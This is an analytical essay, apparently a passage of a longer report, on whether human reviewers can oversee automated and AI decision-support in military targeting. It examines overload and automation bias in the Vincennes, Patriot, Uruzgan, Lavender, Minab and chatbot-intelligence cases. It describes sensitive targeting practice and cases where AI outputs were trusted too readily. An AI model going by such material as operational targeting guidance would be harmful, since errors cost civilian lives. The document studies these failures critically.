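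Queueing theory supports the second step, the backlog. Hill and Gerras add that people under this pressure will make bad decisions, late decisions or none at all. The evidence for this is more mixed, so worse judgement is a serious risk of overload but not a certain result. Some of the small-group experiments that Rudd and Rudd review found that decisions got worse as information arrived faster, but others found that accuracy improved or that output levelled off.

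For the third step, Hill and Gerras say that people can ask for help, give up or improvise. They doubt that help will be available when everyone is overloaded, and they think giving up goes against military culture. That leaves improvisation, and they give three examples: deferring too much to the AI, bundling many recommendations into one decision, and changing the system's settings without permission.

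The research on complacency supports the prediction about deference but suggests a different cause. Hill and Gerras think that people defer to relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against their beliefs. In their account, an officer who believes in careful checking but has no time for it escapes this discomfort by trusting the machine. The people in the flight simulation stopped noticing the software's failures while doing two other tasks, though they had no such conflict to resolve. Excessive trust may therefore begin well before staff feel desperate, so it would be a mistake to wait for them to complain of overload.

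Bundling is harder to judge, because experts also group information to cope with overload. An analyst who has looked at eight vehicles and reports them as one battery has lost little information. But if an officer looks at three targets and then approves 40 with one click, the software has in effect decided the other 37. Hill and Gerras are right that such an officer is no longer really in the loop. The problem is that the officer doesn't know what the bundle contains, so approving a bundle of near-identical, well-understood items might be perfectly safe.

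The settings in question include the urgency assigned to a decision, the time allowed for an answer, the amount of detail on the screen and which decisions the software makes by itself. A backlog gives staff an obvious motive to change these, and people do filter when they have too much to read. However, the essay's examples of unauthorised changes are all hypothetical, and laboratory studies that stop participants from filtering can't measure how often they would try. The danger is plausible, particularly because a changed setting can outlast the rush. A filter that hides lorries, for example, could stay on after everyone has forgotten why it was set.

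Hill and Gerras may also be too quick to dismiss giving up as a response to overload. They are probably right that few officers would walk away from their post in a battle, but the submarine technician has given up on one of several displays while continuing to track ships and plan the use of weapons. An observer would see nothing unusual, because the technician is still working and the display is still on.

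## What did military failures before modern AI show?

After a disaster, investigators can sometimes work out what each person saw, said and missed, even if nobody noticed at the time. Official inquiries did this after an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American missile batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003, and helicopters attacked Afghan civilians in 2010. None of these cases involved modern AI, but people stood between the sensors and the decision to fire, much as human mediators do with Maven.

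### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, put radar tracks and other data on its operators' screens. Its tapes show the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor. But the crew told Captain Will Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led.

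The mistake began with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends an aircraft a radio query and reads the code that comes back. Operators had to re-aim the query by hand to follow an aircraft, and the identification supervisor left it aimed at the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after selecting the airliner. A military code came back, perhaps from an aircraft on the ground, and the supervisor announced that the airliner was an F-14. Aegis itself recorded only a code of the type civil aircraft use.

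The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last minute or so, a petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator reported over an internal voice channel that the aircraft was losing height, although the readout at that station showed it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort data to fit what they expect. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the range, which was falling, or confused the two numbers.

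Rogers's adviser on air defence passed the report on without looking at the readout on his own console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The ship also had an air-warfare coordinator who might have caught the error, but that officer was inexperienced, and the petty officer had in effect taken the lead.

There is good evidence of overload on the Vincennes. The adviser also had to describe the sea battle and the air picture to the task force commander by radio, and Fogarty found that this made it harder for the adviser to assess the aircraft independently. So many people were using the main internal voice channel that its quality suffered, and the crew had to switch between it and another. A jammed gun forced the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots, which threw books and equipment to the floor. When one officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a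 hand to acknowledge him and kept dealing with the gunboats.

Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Overload explains fairly well why Rogers didn't check the altitude himself, but it explains the adviser's failure less well, since a glance at the console would have taken a second or two. Expectation was probably a bigger cause of that failure, because F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

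Aegis collected the right data, but the large display that Rogers and his advisers shared could not show altitude, and the manual IFF query made the first mistake easy to make. The early leaks reported in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* were therefore too simple in blaming the operators and not Aegis. Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give operators psychological tests.

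The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was heading for him and ignoring warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* records that Crowe had first told the public the airliner was diving, so he had some stake in the question. Rogers already believed he was facing an F-14 when he chose to hold fire at 20 miles, so that belief alone had not been enough to make him fire. The altitude report may have changed his decision, but the shrinking distance may have done so too.

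### The Patriot shootdowns

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Fifteen years later, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system trusted computers that were wrong. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

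The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

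The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had, and a Tornado jet descending to land matched them. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power loss that its crew could not see. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that might have identified the jet. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

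The crew therefore had too little information rather than too much. The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including firing doctrine, crew training and the battery's isolation, but not workload. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF. The British list is more helpful, because the IFF failure explains why the Tornado looked suspicious but not why the crew fired so readily.

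Less is public about the F/A-18 shootdown. A battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a coordination centre, which then designated it as a missile track, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries made the same mistake and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary of the inquiry doesn't explain either failure. The batteries used the same type of system, and the centre made its designation after one of them had reported a missile, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it may have seemed.

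The Army asked a team from its research laboratory to explain how it had reached this point. Hawley (2007) describes the team's findings in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crews' training never covered this. Crews practised routines by rote, the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, and Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". The result was automation bias. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because in one sense they did what the Army had trained them to do.

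The British board called the crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", while an Army board said that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to "such a limited standard". Both can be right, because the crew had completed their training but it had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms.

False alarms were a serious danger in this war because real missiles were rare. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised as many false alarms as real ones, and a crew who had learned to trust every alarm could not have told them apart.

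### Uruzgan

The strike in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 comes closest to the problem of the switcher, because people had to follow video, radio and typed chat at once. A US special forces team was working with Afghan troops near the village of Khod when a Predator drone's crew began watching three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians. The team's commander believed the vehicles carried insurgents trying to outflank him. Helicopters attacked the convoy, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

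According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the commander was seven miles from the vehicles and could not see them. He relied on the Predator's crew at an Air Force base in Nevada. The crew watched the video, spoke to the ground team by radio and exchanged chat messages with analysts in Florida, who were watching the same video. The analysts' messages reached the commander only after they were read in Nevada and relayed by radio. Command posts in Afghanistan were supposed to supply their own analysis.

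People interpreted the drone's pictures, taken from high above, without software to label who was in the vehicles. The analysts in Florida reported that they could see children. When the crew and the ground team spoke by radio, they called the children "adolescents", a word that could also describe a fifteen-year-old with a rifle, so the ground team heard a weaker form of the analysts' doubt.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the Predator crew reported inaccurately and "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. The command posts functioned poorly and failed to give the commander evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. The commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were heading.

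These people had much more time than the crews in the other cases. They were under some pressure early on. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory, recounts that at 5:31 the commander of an AC-130 gunship warned that fuel was running out and the aircraft could stay five minutes at most unless it was going to fire. But the helicopters attacked hours later, and McHale credited the ground commander with patience for letting the situation develop.

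Accounts differ on how far overload was to blame. In early 2011 Air Force and Army officials told the New York Times that information overload was an underlying cause, because the crew had to follow the video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges. The official summary of McHale's findings cites shortcomings in training, communication and decision-making but doesn't mention overload. The closest it comes is recommending standard terminology for a "highly-stressed operational environment". A statement by the US Air Force (2010) also lists differences in experience among those involved.

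The official emphasis seems more convincing, although overload may well have contributed. Someone who plays down a message has usually read it, though a busy crew can easily miss a message about children, which would fit the word "ignored". The crew and the command posts also had several hours to ask again, so by the test of whether people still fail when given an unhurried hour, much of the failure was one of competence. Nobody has published a measure of the crew's workload that could settle the question.

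Events after the strike also point to command failure. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* says that the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although the Predator's video showed women and children at the scene. The rush of messages before the attack cannot explain that refusal. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior officers.

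### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its alarms indicated an American nuclear attack. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* recounts how Petrov correctly judged the alarms to be false. People often cite him as proof that a human check on machines works.

In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. The satellites reported one missile and then four more, but he expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds. The satellite system was new, and as an engineer he knew enough about it to suspect a fault. Ground radar, which did not depend on the satellites, showed no missiles as the minutes passed. He still wasn't sure, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused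 the false alarm.

The Patriot crew had been taught to trust their system and had no working link to a wider picture, so they lacked two of Petrov's advantages. Petrov's expectations also happened to favour the right answer. He read five missiles as a fault because he expected a real attack to be much larger, but the same reasoning would have misled him if American planners had chosen to begin with five. The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack and mistook an airliner for a fighter. Judging a signal by existing beliefs can be good reasoning or scenario fulfilment, and the person doing it may not be able to tell which.

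Petrov's one success shows very little about how often people catch such errors. An officer who caught only 30 percent of false alarms would still have had a 30 percent chance of catching this one. An officer who dismissed every alarm would certainly have been right this time, but would also have dismissed a warning of a real attack. Petrov never faced a real attack, so the case doesn't show how often he would have rejected a true warning. He is also famous because he was right, which makes him a poor sample of the officers who did his job.

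### Skill, load, interface and organisation

The table sorts the main causes of the three failures. For Patriot, it covers only the shootdown of the Tornado, because too little is public about that of the F/A-18.

| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | Uruzgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill** | Adviser did not check a report against his own console | Crew had little training in spotting false alarms | Drone crew played down signs of civilians |
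| **Load** | Gun battle, crowded voice channels, under four minutes to decide | About a minute to decide, but few information flows | Video, radio and chat at once, over several hours |
| **Interface** | No altitude on the large display; IFF query that operators moved by hand | Symbol showed a jet as a missile | Analysts' written doubts reached the commander second-hand |
| **Organisation** | Air-defence adviser also had radio duty | Missing codes and equipment; culture of unquestioning trust | Command posts supplied poor analysis |

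Some causes could go in more than one row. The adviser on the Vincennes might have checked his console if he had not been on radio duty, so his lapse may have been due to both load and organisation. Organisational causes are the easiest to find, because an investigator can trace almost any mistake back to whoever trained the person or wrote the procedure. But in the Patriot case the evidence for them is strong, because the Army had already found the problem in its own tests.

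The evidence that overload contributed to the deaths is strongest in the Vincennes case and weakest in the Patriot case. None of the three cases shows that overload alone would have caused the deaths. If the Vincennes crew had been just as busy but had expected an airliner, the petty officer might have read the altitude correctly.

### Hindsight and missing successes

A missed signal nearly always looks more obvious afterwards than it was, because investigators know the outcome and so know which signal mattered. Fogarty's team could follow one aircraft second by second on tape. Rogers's crew were also watching an Iranian patrol plane, a helicopter of their own and two groups of gunboats, and they did not know that one number on one readout would matter most.

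Hindsight can distort witnesses' memories too. Several of the Vincennes crew remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet just before or during the attack. The tapes show that it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell into the sea. Without the tapes, investigators might have accepted the memory as a correct reading. But the tapes did not record what Rogers and his adviser had called up on their consoles.

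Investigators may also focus mainly on whether people followed the rules. Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses Uruzgan to question the assumption that better compliance with the laws of war is the key to protecting civilians. Following the rules also does not guarantee that people identify a target correctly. The Patriot crew followed their rules for self-defence, and Fogarty found that Rogers had acted within his, yet both fired at the wrong aircraft.

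The largest gap in the record is the absence of successes, cases in which crews caught the software's errors. Patriot's 2003 record looks terrible or excellent depending on the denominator. Hawley reports that two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, which indicates how much an order to fire could be trusted. Measured against 41,000 sorties, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 or so, which indicates how much danger a pilot faced on an average flight. Calculating how often crews caught errors would also require the number of times the software wrongly classified an aircraft as a missile and the crew refused to fire.

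Records from the Persian Gulf have the same limitation. In the month before the Vincennes fired, American ships issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft and shot down no airliners. But only two challenges went to commercial aircraft, and few if any of the crews were in a gun battle at the time. So the total doesn't show how often a crew as busy as Rogers's would identify an aircraft correctly.

Investigators who study only failures can easily mistake a common condition for a cause. If voice channels were crowded in nine out of ten wrongful shootdowns and in nine out of ten correct decisions, for example, crowding would not distinguish the two.

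The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat. The two ships' situations were not fully comparable, because the airliner was not flying towards the Sides and the frigate was not fighting gunboats. But communication also failed on the Sides. Two of its crew recognised the aircraft as a civilian flight and believed they had told the officer in charge of tactical decisions, who did not recall hearing it. Investigators learned of this failure only because they were examining the Vincennes's actions.

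## What happened in Gaza and the 2026 Iran war?

Fogarty's team had the Vincennes's tapes and could question its crew. No government has published a comparable investigation of AI decision-support systems in Gaza or the 2026 war with Iran, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. That evidence is still good enough to examine three cases: Israel's Lavender software, the American strike on a school in Minab, and a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship.

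### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, software that scores people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time (Keating, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026). +972 reported that an officer typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

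The Israeli military disputes this account, saying it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the requirements of international law.

The accounts may differ partly because the rules required an independent examination that busy officers skipped. But +972's sources also said that the army had let officers adopt Lavender's list without looking at the intelligence behind it, which contradicts the reply. Nobody outside the military can tell which account is right without seeing the orders.

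If the sources are right, checking that each target was male would have caught very few errors, because software that looks for people who resemble militants probably flags many more men than women by mistake. If, for example, it flagged 900 militants, all men, and 100 civilians, 10 of them female, the check would cut the share of wrong approvals from 10 to 9.1 percent. If 50 of the civilians were female, the share would fall to 5.3 percent.

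The check could catch a phone that a militant had given to a woman, but not one he had given to another man. It would also miss errors that +972's sources described, in which a policeman or rescue worker was mistaken for a militant because his calls resembled a militant's, or a man was mistaken for a militant because they shared a name. The check did not show the officer who else was in the building.

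On +972's account, command policy is the best explanation of the outcome, and overload is a weaker one. One source told +972 that he approved dozens of targets a day in this way. At 20 seconds each, 60 reviews take 20 minutes. At five minutes each, they would take five hours, which is a lot but still fits in a shift. The officers may have had other work, and commanders wanted targets quickly, but commanders also decided what an officer had to check. A more skilled officer who followed the same rule would have caught no more errors.

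The approval logs could settle much of this because they would show how long each review lasted and how many targets officers rejected. The sample behind the 10 percent figure would show what the military counted as an error. If the military's reply is accurate, there should also be records of the independent examinations.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. After news of bombs in Tehran, the staff had phoned parents to collect their children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), but some pupils were still waiting when the missiles hit.

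Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. The count of 157 has the best support because Airwars matched it to names, but it is a minimum.

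The strike was almost certainly American. The UN mission attributes it to two US cruise missiles. In March, The New York Times (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had also pointed to American forces. Admiral Cooper of Central Command later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had done it. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been to blame, but questioned the public evidence.

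The school building had once been part of the base. A wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Air Force Times cites. The school also had its own website. But US military databases still listed the site as a Guard facility in 2026.

An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the analyst recorded it in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

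This was a shared-source error, but the correct information was already in a colleague's note, in newer satellite images and on a public website. Anyone who looked beyond the database had a reasonable chance of finding it.

### Warnings and missing checks

Commanders may also have been warned. Three sources told CNN that senior officials received messages saying that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Two of the sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. Central Command did not respond to a news outlet's questions about this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

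It is unclear how many targets carried such a warning. If only a few did, commanders ignored a fairly specific danger. If most did, the warning could hardly have drawn attention to the school, and staff may have dismissed it by habit, as the submarine technician does with alerts that never clear. That would still be a poor excuse, because warnings on most of the targets are a reason to check the list again.

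Other checks were weak or missing. US targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone did it. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan describes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

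Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told The Intercept (2026) that staff commonly work from outdated imagery and that the first images and intelligence on a target are "just the start" of the work. He considers the strike a failure of basic targeting standards. He also told the Associated Press that the Pentagon's list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, was well known to be out of date, and that cuts to the centre had stopped its work to update it. Bryant lost his job in those cuts, or at least left around that time, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the Bloomberg account supports what he says about the cuts.

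### What part did Maven play?

In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was due to human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to Maven, citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan reports that some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

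Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is too strong, because the investigation described in the article found that old intelligence and the loss of civilian-harm staff were also to blame.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Maven could have processed a wrong entry as its engineers intended, while staff relied on it to catch a kind of error it was not checking for. That would mean they didn't fully understand how the system could fail. This explanation is harder to reconcile with CNN's report that warnings appeared. The warnings may have appeared in a different program, or the commanders who saw them may not have been the people who trusted Maven.

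A person seems to have approved the strike, as is usual with Maven, and no credible source claims that the software ordered it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg also describes Maven as informing a human decision. The officer who approved the strike apparently did not know that the building was a school, so the approval did not prevent it. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know either.

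### The unpublished inquiry

An officer from outside Central Command led the formal investigation and submitted a first version in April 2026. Central Command then kept it. A US official told CNN that the command needed to investigate further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 23 October. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections.

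CNN's sources also say the Pentagon never asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed review of imagery and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. The official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, but one of the sources disagreed, saying both could have been done at the same time. Whatever its cause, the delay matters because Central Command restricted access to interviews that could have helped other commanders avoid the same mistake while strikes continued.

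The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Neither conclusion depends on how much Maven contributed.

The school most likely became a target because of bad data and stayed on the list because of command policy. Commanders chose the date and size of the opening attack. A letter from a group of senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) points out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so there was time to check at least the oldest entries. If CNN's sources are wrong about the warnings, the case against the commanders is only slightly weaker, because they were still responsible for vetting the list.

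Skill probably mattered too. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Maven's logs could show when the school entered the list and what the approving officer saw. Investigators would also need the vetting records and the history of the warnings, including who dismissed them and how many other targets had such warnings.

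### A thousand targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. That averages about one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so neither this rate nor the figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days shows how long anyone looked at each target.

Much of the work also happened before the war. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" for the first strikes. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, says officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack.

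The average review time depends on the number of reviewers, the hours they worked and the number of candidate targets they reviewed, including those they rejected. If 100 analysts each spent 40 hours reviewing a total of 1,000 candidates, the average would be 4 hours per candidate. If 20 analysts each spent 40 hours reviewing a total of 3,000, it would be 16 minutes. These examples are hypothetical, but both are compatible with 1,000 strikes on the first day.

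Even the true average could be misleading, because a target might have had ten hours of study in 2014 and only a brief look in 2026. At Minab, it mattered how recently anyone had compared the database entry with the building. The reviews after 2019 also took time, but they didn't change the database.

There is still some evidence of haste. Bloomberg reported that work on lists of proposed targets took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. An order for an extensive assault came only in the final days of February, which left staff much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that people may be unable to keep up. That is plausible, but nobody has published the staffing figures needed to test it.

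Witnesses also told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Authenticating a target means confirming that the system has identified it correctly. Minab strongly supports the point about approval, since a person approved the strike on a school there. It gives less support to the point about speed in the article's title. The database entry had been wrong for years, and a slower officer who consulted the same database would have approved the same strike. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for newer information.

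### Changes to the software

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The armed forces also added more public information to the targeting process and strengthened the procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

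These changes address the right problem, because they add information from outside the old database. A comparison with an ordinary online map might have raised a question about the school. But Maven still can't correct the official databases. Even if an analyst spots a wrong entry and drops the target, the entry could produce the same target a year later unless somebody fixes it by hand.

New warnings also help only if people act on them, and commanders failed to do so in February, if CNN's sources are right. Staff who expected the old version to catch stale intelligence may trust the new one even more. Planting outdated entries in an exercise would show whether they do.

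### The false report about a Chinese ship

Two days after the hearing, CNN reported a case in which a person did catch an AI's error, but only just in time. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the Iran war. The intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

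The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that this format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

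The military began preparing to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts that officials looked closely at the intelligence and found the mistake only shortly before the planned operation. They called off the operation.

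All of this rests on anonymous sources, and officials have neither confirmed nor denied it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately respond to questions for The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but the claim about war is one person's judgement of what China would have done.

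It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and who found the error. Schuler and Ynet credit officials who re-examined the intelligence, while The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. If someone other than the original analyst went back to the intelligence, the military had an independent check that worked, but if the original analyst had second thoughts, the report's readers may have missed the error.

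People who consider the human check essential can fairly point out that a person stopped the operation, and that the chatbot's second task only made the error harder to see. Others, who see the check as the weak point, can reply that the error got past the analyst and enough later readers for aircraft to be launched. One failure and one success are too few to show how often people catch such errors. The case also doesn't show that a late check will usually work. Boarding a ship takes preparation, which gave people time to reconsider, and the risk of a clash with China gave them a strong reason to. If the false report had led only to closer surveillance of the ship, it might not have been checked again, and could have stayed on file as support for the next report.

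Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. It may well be, but nobody has said what the analyst did to check the answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers, who didn't question where their data came from or pass on their uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. Her explanation fits the case better than overload does, because no source has said the analyst was short of time.

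The first mistake was therefore most likely due to a lack of skill. An analyst who understood how chatbots fail would have compared the answer with the manifest before circulating it. Command policy probably explains why the report got so far. CNN found that different parts of the military use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. If reports had been required to say where AI contributed and to link each claim to its source, readers would have had a reason to check sooner.

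The chat log would show what the analyst asked and whether the chatbot expressed any doubt. The manifest would show whether the mistake was visible from the start or the chatbot had bad data. A record of who opened the report and when someone first questioned it would show how many people missed the error before one caught it.

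## Can better filtering and staffing relieve overloaded mediators?

A headquarters can relieve an overloaded human mediator by passing on fewer reports or by sharing them among more people. It can also change how people practise and how fast they have to work. Most of these remedies move part of the judgement elsewhere, so the headquarters may end up relying on an untested filter or specialist.

### Condensation and distillation

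Matei and Reed propose filtering information in two stages. In the first, condensation, software turns raw video, messages and documents into structured records. Computer vision labels roads, waterways and buildings. A graph database stores links between people, places, events and resources, which might show that two enemy units draw fuel from the same depot. A vector database links items by meaning, so a search for bridge damage can also find a photograph of it or a report that describes it in other words. In the second, distillation, AI agents search these records for what a particular commander needs and pass on an answer, a short summary or a ranked list of plans.

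The commander decides what is relevant by setting critical information requirements, the few questions whose answers are most likely to affect a decision. Matei and Reed describe a French design in which the commander and staff set three to five of these. Simple rules trigger alerts for simple facts, such as a damaged bridge, while people and software work together on harder matters, such as a change in the enemy's posture. All alerts go to one dashboard, where staff check their accuracy and adjust the thresholds.

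In Matei and Reed's example, a battalion commander gets one message instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges. The message says the main supply route is compromised and recommends another within four hours. At two minutes each, the 40 updates would have taken 80 minutes to read. But the commander can't tell from the message whether the updates came from 40 observers or from one drone video that everyone forwarded. The commander must also have asked for the right information. If the requirements cover only bridges and armour, the commander may hear nothing about refugees on the alternative route. Staff who check the alerts can find false alarms, but not events the software didn't flag.

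### The cadet simulation

*An Analytic Framework for Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Automation Enabled Command*, by Mitchell, Sheffield and colleagues, describes a study in which no officers took part and no AI decision aid was running. Matei and Reed cite the study as evidence that AI speeds up decisions. They describe it as trials at West Point in which decision aids cut the sensor-to-shooter time (from detecting a target to firing at it) from 11.0 minutes to 7.7.

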